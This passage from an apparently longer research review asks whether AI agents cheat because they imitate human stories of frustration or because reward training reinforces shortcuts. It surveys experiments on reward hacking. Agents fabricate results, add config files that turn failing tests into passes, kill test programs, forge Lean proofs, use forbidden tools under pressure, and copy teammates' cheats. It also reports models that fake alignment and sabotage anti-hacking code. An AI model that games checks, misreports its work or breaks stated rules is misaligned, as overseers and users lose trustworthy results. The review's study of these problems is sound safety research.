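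A longer chain gives an agent more chances to cheat, so more chains would include cheating even if the agent's chance of cheating at each step stayed the same. If it cheated on 2% of steps regardless of what came before, it would cheat at least once in 4% of two-step chains (1 − 0.98²), 8% of four-step chains, 10% of five-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains. Growing tiredness would make this curve steeper towards the end. Neither pattern has a jump at five steps followed by a plateau.

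Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one an agent can't check for itself. In the first four steps of a data task, for example, the agent can count the rows or compare its output with the required format. In the fifth, the grader evaluates the agent's model on data the agent never sees. The other three families also have a hidden check at the fifth step, such as a memory limit that only the grader measures. An agent that can't confirm its honest work is good enough has more reason to produce something that merely looks right.

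Thaman's explanation fits the jump better than tiredness does, but the evidence is thin. Each of the 13 models ran only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five of 65 chains with an exploit. The explanation fits the plateau a little less well, because the sixth step also has a hidden check, which should add to the temptation. Chains built from much smaller tasks, such as comparing version numbers, showed a similar trend at lower rates, although those tasks don't follow the same six-step plan. Thaman didn't test whether moving the hidden check to the second step would also move the jump.

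### Why harder tasks bring more cheating

Thaman also made a harder variant of each step, with two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. The same shortcuts were still available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants and 12 on the standard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
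| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard variants. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance on its own, but the pattern across the models is very unlikely to be.

Thaman concludes that models take a shortcut when it is simple relative to the honest solution. For a person, one disadvantage of the honest solution would be that hard work is tiring. An agent feels no effort, so the honest solution must have some other disadvantage, which may be a higher risk of mistakes. Suppose each tool call has a 99% chance of going right and a single mistake ruins the result. An honest solution with 12 calls then succeeds 89% of the time, and one with 23 calls succeeds 79% of the time. A two-call shortcut succeeds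 98% of the time, so its advantage grows from 9 percentage points to 19 as the honest solution goes from 12 calls to 23.

Under the simple training rule described earlier, the log-odds of cheating grow in proportion to that advantage, so cheating would spread twice as fast on the longer tasks. A model trained on a mixture of tasks could therefore learn to take shortcuts mainly when a task looks long, as if it were avoiding effort, even though long tasks do not tire it.

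The script account can also explain the table. Harder tasks produce more errors and dead ends, which could strengthen a frustration-like state, and so could the tighter limits. Thaman changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents responded to the length of the honest route, the failures along it or the shortage of time.

One of R1-Zero's excuses does suggest a pattern learned from human text. When it invented scores for a model it hadn't trained, it reasoned that it should submit something valid "given time constraints". The system prompt didn't mention a deadline, and Thaman describes the task prompts as containing only the problem, the file locations and the required output, although the harness did stop every episode after 15 minutes. Running out of time is a common excuse in human writing, but R1-Zero's use of it doesn't show that the excuse caused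 the cheating.

### Cheating with nothing to gain

People who cheat usually gain something, such as money, status or the satisfaction of meeting a goal. A deployed agent gains nothing of the kind, because developers use reward only to adjust the weights during training.

Under the optimization account, an agent can cheat even when it gains nothing by doing so. In the worked example, the model cheated in half its episodes after 51 training steps. If training stopped there, it would keep cheating at that rate, because the reward had already changed its weights. Similarly, a typist who was marked down for putting only one space after a full stop when she learned on a typewriter may still type two spaces decades later.

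The script account only requires that the character the model plays has something to lose. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, and an actor can play a bankrupt gambler without being in debt. In the blackmail test, where the assistant was about to be replaced, the "desperate" pattern spiked as Anthropic's model reasoned that only seven minutes remained.

Both accounts are therefore compatible with agents having no real stakes. But they make different predictions about stakes described in the prompt. If an agent is playing a character, it should cheat more when that character has more to lose. If it is following a habit strengthened by reward, the description should matter only when it changes how the agent interprets its instructions, or when similar wording accompanied rewarded shortcuts in training.

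### Experiments that raise the stakes

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on described stakes. It used 979 scenarios in which an agent had a job to do and two tools for doing it. One tool was safe, and the instructions warned the agent not to use the other and explained the harm it would cause, so using it to finish the job counts as cheating. The safe tool always returned an error and a message saying the fault was in the system, not in the agent's request.

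The agent had up to 12 turns. If it hadn't used the forbidden tool by then, it received a message that raised the pressure and got up to 12 more turns. This could repeat through 12 increasingly severe messages. Each scenario ran once for each of six kinds of pressure. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 3.6% to 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

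These figures exaggerate the effect of the stakes. An agent that received all 12 messages also had up to 13 times as many turns, and the safe tool failed every time the agent tried it. No comparison group received 12 neutral messages, so some of the increase may come from repeated failure or from being asked again. But much of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which wouldn't happen if only the number of turns mattered.

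The comparison between kinds of pressure avoids this problem, because the schedule was the same for all six.

| Kind of pressure | What the messages described | Used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The organisation losing money | 49.0% |
| Weaker oversight | A falling chance of getting caught | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | Less computing power, memory and reliable data | 48.2% |
| Time | An approaching deadline | 46.4% |
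| Self-preservation | The agent losing functions or being replaced | 45.3% |
| Power | More influence and recognition for the agent | 42.8% |

What was at stake made little difference. Threats to the agent and rewards for it had slightly less effect than trouble for the organisation. Renaming the forbidden tool mattered far more. When Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

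The severity of the stakes doesn't seem to have mattered much either. On average, 35% of the misuse came before any pressure and another 23% after the first and mildest message. At the lowest intensity, a deadline was still more than six months away. The last message, at the highest intensity, accounted for just over 1%. Some decline is to be expected, because the agents most likely to misuse the tool would have done so early in any case. But if a looming catastrophe drove them, the later messages should have set off more misuse than they did. GPT-4o came closest to that pattern, with its misuse spread much more evenly over the 12 messages.

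Jiang and Tang found a smaller effect when they combined urgency with a conflict between the task and the rules. In one case, the user urgently had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules banned flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the trains, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it explained that no permitted route existed. Across all tasks, GPT-4o passed 71% of rule checks under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 47%.

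The researchers also hid the urgent messages and the tool failures from the part of the agent that made the plan. This cut Gemini's decline from 22 to 13 percentage points but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. They take this as confirmation that perceived pressure causes the violations. But most of GPT-4o's decline remained, so its main cause was probably the conflict in the task itself.

Newer models can also respond strongly to incentives. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) placed agents in simulated economies where they could gain by breaking a rule and no user was malicious. In one scene, GPT-5.4 broke the rules 66.7% of the time under pressure and never in the control condition. But this is only one scene, and the rate was identical in every repeat, which suggests that it rests on few cases.

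### Which account the comparison hurts

Agents do not get physically tired and receive no real reward while working, but neither fact counts against either account. The lack of fatigue would be a problem only for the view that an agent's restraint literally runs out. The results can be explained without that view, since longer contexts, hidden checks and accumulated failures can all make an agent cheat more as it goes on.

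The weak effect of the agent's own stakes is evidence against one version of the script account, in which the assistant behaves like a person afraid for his job. Ozer and Nti's finding that a shutdown threat made no difference to cheating in their coding tasks is also evidence against it. A supporter can reply that the assistant plays a helpful character, who would worry more about the user's deadline than about its own survival. The table fits that reply, but the difference is only a few percentage points. Developers may also have trained models specifically not to act on threats to themselves.

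The optimization account is also incomplete. The agent that refused to book a flight and the agent that booked one had the same weights and faced the same timetable. Only the urgency differed, so a fixed habit of taking shortcuts can't explain why they acted differently. The account also has to assume that the agent takes urgent wording as a sign of which instruction matters more, or that training had somehow linked urgency to reward. Neither group of researchers could examine what the developers had rewarded.

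## Can dishonesty escalate in an agent that forgets each episode?

People who get away with a small lie may find the next one easier and tell a bigger one. An ordinary agent can't get used to lying this way, because it starts each episode with an empty context. If its cheating still grows across episodes, something other than memory must carry over the effect of the earlier cheating.

### How lies grow in people

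*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) reviews an experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues in which people's lies grew over repeated trials. Each participant saw photographs of jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse picture, on how much each jar contained. The partner was secretly working for the researchers. In one condition, the participant earned more and the partner earned less when the partner guessed too high. The 55 participants overstated the amounts by about £7 on average, and by more as the 60 trials went on. Their lies also grew when a high guess paid both players. In a follow-up experiment, lies that benefited only the partner didn't grow.

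Garrett and colleagues analysed brain scans from 25 of the participants. The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded less to later lies than to earlier lies of the same size. The more the response per pound of dishonesty fell from one trial to the next, the larger the following lie tended to be. Participants never found out what each lie had earned them, so seeing their lies rewarded can't explain why the lies grew. Engelmann and Fehr describe the increase in dishonesty as small but gradual. They think the shrinking response could be fading guilt, but they want firmer evidence, such as a matching fall in bodily arousal.

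David Welsh and colleagues tested whether small infractions lead to larger ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers see who had cheated. One group earned $0.25 for each correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group earned $2.50 in every round, and a third earned nothing until the last round, when it got $2.50. Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others.

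Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, explain that Welsh and colleagues also measured how much people rationalised just before the last opportunity to cheat. Gradual increases in pay led to more rationalising, which in turn went with more cheating. In Reeck and Ariely's own pilot experiment, 36 students judged 100 times which side of a box held more dots. One answer always paid 5 cents and the other half a cent, whichever was correct. By the end, 19 of the students were giving the better-paid answer every time. They also answered faster after they switched, which the researchers take as a sign that they had stopped deliberating, though practice could have made them faster too. (Dan Ariely worked on Garrett's experiment as well as the retracted 2012 paper on honesty, so replications by other groups would be especially useful.)

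Other results suggest the opposite. In the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had committed minor corruption first. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* found a slight downward trend in dishonesty over time in its first experiment, and suggests that paying participants differently may explain the conflict with Garrett's result.

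The slippery slope, the idea that small wrongs lead to big ones, is common in writing, so a model could learn it from text even if people don't behave this way. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, described his own crimes as a slippery slope. A model that learned this idea might cheat more seriously after reading about its own small cheats.

### What an agent would need

Escalation of the kind Garrett studied needs a record of past acts and a response that weakens as the record grows. An agent can have the record, since its context contains what it has already done in an episode, and notes and shared files can preserve cheats from earlier episodes. Training can also carry the effects of those cheats forward by changing the weights, but this gives the model a new tendency, not a record.

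The weakening response is harder to find. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that Qwen's readings for guilt and shame rose before it first edited a test. Such a state could in principle fade with repetition, but they tracked the readings only around a first edit, not over repeated cheating.

An agent can cheat more often without cheating in worse ways. Garrett measured the size of each lie, whereas most experiments on agents count how many cheat.

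### Earlier cheats in the same context

In the word game from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models each played 20 runs of ten games and kept a memory from game to game. Once a model had used the hidden answer file, it almost always used it again, and the researchers call hacking "addictive".

A higher rate of hacking after a first hack has simpler explanations than the growing appetite that word suggests. Once a model has found the answer file, it can go straight to it in every later game. The runs may also have differed from the start. Suppose that in half of them the model tended to use the file in 90% of games, and in the other half it never did. The overall rate would be 45%, but the rate after a first hack would be 90%, even if hacking had no effect on what the model did next.

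*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to separating habit from copying. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, with each agent counted once per round it played. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles, each with one faulty test, and their instructions banned writing code for particular test inputs. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In many of them, the agent could open a record of code from earlier submissions. The code was usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

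In one experiment, Vaid placed an accepted cheat in the record and described it as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated when the code was supposedly a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was supposedly their own. If agents cheated because they had become used to their own cheating, their own record should have had the stronger effect. The result looks more like imitation, though the agents had only read about the earlier attempt and had not made it themselves.

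Earlier cheating can also affect a new task. Vaid gave agents a second puzzle in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first puzzle, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The old code solved a different puzzle, so the agents couldn't copy it and had carried over something more general, such as the idea that this kind of solution gets accepted. But the first puzzle was still in their context, and the cheating didn't have to become more serious.

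### Notes from one episode to the next

To remove that context, Vaid had a fresh agent solve the second puzzle with only the first agent's written notes. The difference nearly disappeared. The fresh agents cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it hadn't. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could be chance. The experiment found no clear evidence that ordinary working notes pass tolerance for cheating from one agent to the next.

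Notes can be much more effective if they contain the exploit itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. It saved this in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

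A saved note on how to cheat is enough to produce this escalation, even if the agent reading it has never cheated before and has no reluctance to lose. A person whose scruples gradually weaken could leave a similar record.

### Cheats in a shared record

In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no teammate's cheating to copy. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

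The first cheats therefore came mostly from a statement about how the work would be judged, with no teammate's example to copy. That fits the optimization account well, because training on test results rewards a model for whatever passes. It also fits agents taking the instructions literally. Frustration isn't needed to explain the cheating, although the agents could run the tests and see them fail.

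Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced their own records. Nearly all agents may have been inclined to cheat on some puzzles, and teams working on those puzzles would also have had more cheats in their records. Vaid avoided this problem in later experiments by planting the cheats.

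| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect comes from the first accepted cheat, and two more add little. A response that weakened gradually with exposure would more likely produce a gradual rise, although Luna was already close to the maximum after the first cheat.

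Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", though they copied it far more often when it was labelled as accepted than when it had a rejection, a reversed acceptance or no label. Adding a line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated (34%). The 34% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no group that saw an empty record.

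One of Vaid's two explanations is that an accepted cheat may act as permission, much as people are more willing to break a rule when others have broken it with approval. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. Vaid also trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

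The other explanation is that the record shows the agent how to cheat. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat may be the only code the agent has seen pass. This would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. They may have copied accepted ones more because acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed.

The effect of permission gives the script account some support, since models could have learned from human text to follow what a group approves of, though this has little to do with frustration. But a model trained on rewards would also pay attention to a label showing which work passed, so the label's effect doesn't favour either account. A smaller experiment is closer to the original script. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Other agents' failures might trigger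 a pattern learned from stories, or they might just indicate that honest code won't pass.

### Spread through larger groups

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the code carried an "accepted" label. On one puzzle, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

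On another puzzle, the agents in the networks made 3,055 submissions and never cheated, although a planted agent was cheating there too. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the task. If exposure alone made agents more willing to cheat, we'd expect at least a few cheats on the second puzzle.

The spread of cheating across a network can also look like escalation, even when no individual agent has changed. An agent with an honest neighbour in one round may have a cheating neighbour in the next, and cheat for that reason alone. Total cheating rises because more agents see a neighbour cheat.

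It is harder to establish that cheating spreads between agents outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have given them a justification for something they were already doing.

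In Vaid's experiments, seeing accepted cheats increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Human conformity learned from text can't explain this difference by itself, because all these models learned from largely the same text. Later training must matter too, although Vaid couldn't tell which part of it.

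### Cheating passed between coding agents

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, finds a different order among the models. (Its first author is not the Hu of the Anthropic work on documents about reward hacking.) The researchers first trained small open models to cheat, using synthetic documents about a testing program and then reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with exploitable tests. One trained model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes. Another, based on Gemma 3 12B, mostly ended the test program before it could record a failure.

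Other agents then received three, five or ten of these submissions as examples of a teammate's work on different problems. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the exploitable tests and failed a stricter check. After seeing ten examples that used the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The other trick, a command that ends the program, spread much less, to 19% for Opus 4.7 and 15% for Gemini. A programmer might plausibly reuse a configuration file, but the command has no apparent connection to the problem.

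This too is imitation of what the agent can see. A target agent had no history of cheating, and whether it copied a trick depended heavily on what the code looked like. A low rate of copying doesn't necessarily show good character, since some models may have been unable to recognise or reproduce the trick.

The source model's training, before the agents met, bears more directly on the two accounts. A source model trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost no cheating. Knowledge from text and reward for using it therefore both seem to have been necessary, as in the combined hypothesis. However, the documents described a testing program, not people getting frustrated.

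Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheater. Each new agent received the previous agent's passing submissions, and passed its own on to the next. Let x be the share of passing submissions that are hacks, k the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one example is a hack, and u₀ its chance of passing honestly when none is. If hacks are rare, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx and so produces a hack with a probability of about kxθ₁. Dividing by the share of its submissions that pass gives the hacks' share in the next round:

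x′ ≈ Rx, where R = kθ₁ / u₀

Like an infection, cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five examples and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If the agent solves 90% of problems honestly, R is 0.56, and hacks fall from 1% to about 0.2% after three handovers. If it solves only 30% honestly, R is 1.67, and hacks rise from 1% to nearly 5% over the same period. Hard tasks therefore favour cheating much as they do in reinforcement learning, even though no weights change.

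On hard tasks, several chains kept cheating after the original source was gone. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, agents used the trick of ending the program early more often, and their comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. This resembles the rationalising that Welsh measured, but it grew across a series of agents, none of which remembered the whole series.

The justifications may have made later agents cheat more. Hu and colleagues gave other models five examples from the sixth agent in such a chain and let them revise failed submissions. Qwen3-235B cheated on 83% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 16% when the examples came from the original Gemma source. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 17% and 0%. Both the code and the comments had changed along the chain, so the comments may not explain the whole difference. Still, an excuse could influence the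 next agent that reads it even if it had no effect on the agent that wrote it.

Failure seems to make cheating more likely here too. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the configuration file in its first submission, but when that submission failed, it went on to produce a confirmed hack in up to 25% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from about 4% in first submissions to 19% after a failure. The later rates cover only problems the model had already failed, which are harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failing. Both accounts still predict the increase, and it shows why a test that stops at the first submission can miss cheating.

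### What training leaves in the weights

An agent's earlier cheating can change it permanently only during training. Training is also where cheating most clearly becomes more severe as well as more common.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models on a series of tasks with loopholes, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear and moving on to more serious deception. In well under 1% of trials, models that had gone through the series rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Teaching the models not to exploit the early tasks made the rewriting rarer but didn't eliminate it.

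Training had made certain actions more likely, and the change extended to a situation that training hadn't covered. The model had no memory of flattering anyone, so this was not the same slippery slope as with Welsh's rising payments, although the order of the tasks was similar.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a stronger effect in 2025. They taught a model ways to exploit tests, then trained it with rewards on programming tasks where the exploits worked. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that as soon as the model hacked successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores worsened on every test of misconduct. It gave more deceptive answers, pretended to share its developers' aims and became more willing to take harmful actions as an agent. When it worked on a project meant to prevent reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code.

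Minor and serious misconduct rose at the same time, which is evidence against a slippery slope. If the model had been getting used to wrongdoing step by step, minor misconduct should have appeared first. The simultaneous rise fits generalization better, meaning that training on one kind of cheating changed something that affects many kinds of behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), propose that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate reward hacking with misalignment in general, so rewarding hacking also brought out other misaligned behavior. In support, they found that a single line in the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable (inoculation prompting) prevented much of the wider misconduct.

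If they are right, reward made the model cheat, and human text determined which other behaviors came with the cheating. Text would still have an important role, but a different one from supplying a script in which failure leads to frustration and then to excuses. The model would be acting like the sort of character who cheats, rather than like someone whose conscience has gradually weakened.

Cheating doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. The released versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 showed none on the same tests, although 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated in Thaman's benchmark. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports models that carried their cheating from code to chess without becoming egregiously misaligned.

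Fine-tuning on examples can have similar effects without reinforcement learning. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) reports that models trained to exploit harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Other researchers varied the amount of harm. They generated 8,993 written tasks, each explaining how the reward would be calculated and making clear that the rewarded shortcut was forbidden. In one task, a drone pilot gets points for every fire it detects and has a welding torch that could start fires.

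After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on shortcuts that did only minor harm, it took seriously harmful ones in 78% of the relevant tasks, up from 28%. Fine-tuning on tasks without oversight also raised how often it cheated by evading oversight, from 23% to 50% of cases. Garrett's and Welsh's theories are about such increases in severity, which Vaid's experiments didn't measure.

Every task stated how to score well, so the examples may still have simply taught GPT-4.1 to do whatever the stated reward favoured, regardless of the harm. A model that had learned this rule would take serious shortcuts as readily as minor ones, without first becoming comfortable with the minor ones. The optimization account explains that well, even though the training used examples instead of rewards.

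Training can also change how a model describes its own cheating. Hu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for passing exploitable tests while telling it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would exploit them. Afterwards, the model could still correctly identify ending the test program early as a hack when someone else did it, but when asked about doing the same thing itself, it was more likely than before to say that this *prevented* reward hacking. Bandura described this kind of excuse, which gives the act a harmless name. A person might start using it after many small compromises, but this model learned it over 500 steps of training and would offer it in its first episode after training.

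## What experiments could tell the two explanations apart?

Most models tested so far had already been through training that outsiders can't inspect, so their cheating could have come from text or from reward. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change either the text a model is trained on, the behavior its training rewards or what happens inside it, while keeping everything else the same.

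| Test | Script account predicts | Optimization account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cues without payoff: failures pile up for a model that nobody has rewarded for a shortcut | Cheating rises, and rises more if the failures read like mounting frustration | Cheating stays rare, whatever the tone |
| Payoff without failure cues: training rewards a shortcut, but the context shows no failures | Cheating stays low until failures appear | Cheating spreads |
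| A loophole with no precedent in human writing | Models mostly overlook it and prefer familiar cheats | Models learn it as readily as a familiar one, once they have stumbled on it |
| The same test at successive training checkpoints | Cheating after failure is there by the end of pretraining | It starts near zero and grows as shortcuts earn reward |
| Removal of the frustration-like state while failures continue | Cheating falls sharply | Cheating hardly changes |

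The combined hypothesis is that models first learn a link between failure and cheating from text, and reward then strengthens it. If this is right, a model that has only been pretrained should occasionally cheat after failing, and it should do so much more often once training has rewarded cheating.

The test with an unfamiliar loophole is the hardest to run fairly, because a model is less likely to stumble on a cheat that nobody has written about and might fail to use it for that reason alone. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied models in an invented trading world and an invented programming language, "Python 4". A flaw that existed only in such a language would have no human precedent. Researchers could then show models the new flaw and a familiar one equally often, and compare how quickly each one spreads under the same reward.

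### Changing what a model reads

The most direct test of the script account would be to pretrain a model without human stories of failure and cheating. *Alignment Pretraining* did something similar with text about AI, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens. For one model, other text replaced the 9.3% that a filter had flagged for discussing AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Two others were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well. The models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

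| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, questions used to write the documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads clearly affects how it answers such questions. But picking one of two written options isn't cheating on a task, and all four models still read about people who cheat. The order also changed after later training. The model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AIs then gave fewer misaligned answers than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

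Filtering out the human pattern would be much harder. Frustrated people who cut corners appear in all kinds of writing, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove much of what a model learns about people. If the filtered model cheated less, it might not have learned the human pattern, or it might just be worse at working out what a grader will accept. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained with as much text removed about some other human trouble, such as grief. Each of these pretraining runs also took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, so few groups could afford several.

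Another method, midtraining, takes less compute. It adds documents to a pretrained model before the later stages. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with their two sets of documents about a fictional Claude. Both sets used words about reward and hacking at similar rates, so vocabulary alone shouldn't explain a difference in their effects. In the largest model, reward hacking on the loosely judged office tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after documents in which Claude always hacks, and fell to 3.5% after documents in which it never does. But one of the other models didn't hack more after the first set, and the smallest didn't hack less after the second.

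The two sets of documents differed in their claims about training as well as in Claude's character. The first set described Anthropic's training environments as vulnerable and hacking as the most efficient way to earn reward. The second described the environments as secure and following the user's intent as the way to earn the most reward. A model could have cheated more because it had taken on a character, or because it had learned from the documents that cheating earns reward. A clean test of the script account would need documents that vary how people or AIs react to failure without mentioning what gets rewarded.

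Effects like these may not last through heavy reward training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the pretraining study's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training that rewarded checkable results. Averaged over the agentic tests, which included impossible programming tasks, the three copies didn't differ significantly. On the chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient.

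This experiment tests fairly directly whether fiction about AI changes how a reward-trained model handles an impossible task, and there was no clear effect. The result is weaker evidence about human stories, because pretraining already includes an enormous number of them. Adding a few more may make no difference even if the original ones matter a great deal.

Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of later training can override what a model learned from documents. Their models assigned ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet in conversation the model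 endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Two of their other results matter for designing such a test. Documents worked less well when they described a rule without showing anyone follow it, so essays about cheating may have less effect than stories in which someone cheats. In a model that answered without written reasoning, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the final stage of training used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning.

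The effects of midtraining can persist through later training. Anthropic reports that midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification, followed by fine-tuning on aligned behaviour, reduced misaligned actions by agents. The combination worked better than fine-tuning alone at every fine-tuning dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. In that case, though, the fine-tuning encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

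### Starting before outcome training

Researchers can also rule out earlier rewards by using a model from before such rewards were standard. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, both from late 2024, for this reason. They argue that in a newer model, earlier reinforcement learning could interact with the cheating they wanted to study, or hide it.

In their experiment, the models solved problems honestly at first, but then cheating took over. To find out why, the researchers switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. The researchers then capped how many correct answers could influence the weights at each training step. The lower the cap, the sooner cheating took over in both models.

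This experiment comes close to rewarding cheating without giving the models cues of failure. The models wrote each response from scratch. Their earlier failures shaped the weights but never appeared in the context, so a character had no series of failures to react to. Cheating still spread, and it spread faster when honest work received less reward, as the optimization account predicts. A hard problem might still have caused something like frustration within a single response, but the cap changed only what training rewarded.

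The experiment can't show whether visible failures would have increased the cheating, because no group saw any. A model from 2024 may also have been trained in a way that rewards results. Khalifa and colleagues describe it as common practice to keep a model-written example only if its result passes a check. Training on such examples teaches a model much the same thing as rewarding it for passing, and a few of the examples may have passed by cheating.

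Earlier reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be necessary for a model to learn to cheat. Wu and Tang gave the same training with the loophole to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two newer models that had already had some reinforcement learning. After training, the Qwen models cheated in 79% and 75% of responses, about as often as Llama and less often than Phi-4-mini. Four models from three families are too few to show how much earlier reinforcement learning adds to cheating.

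### Crossing text with reward

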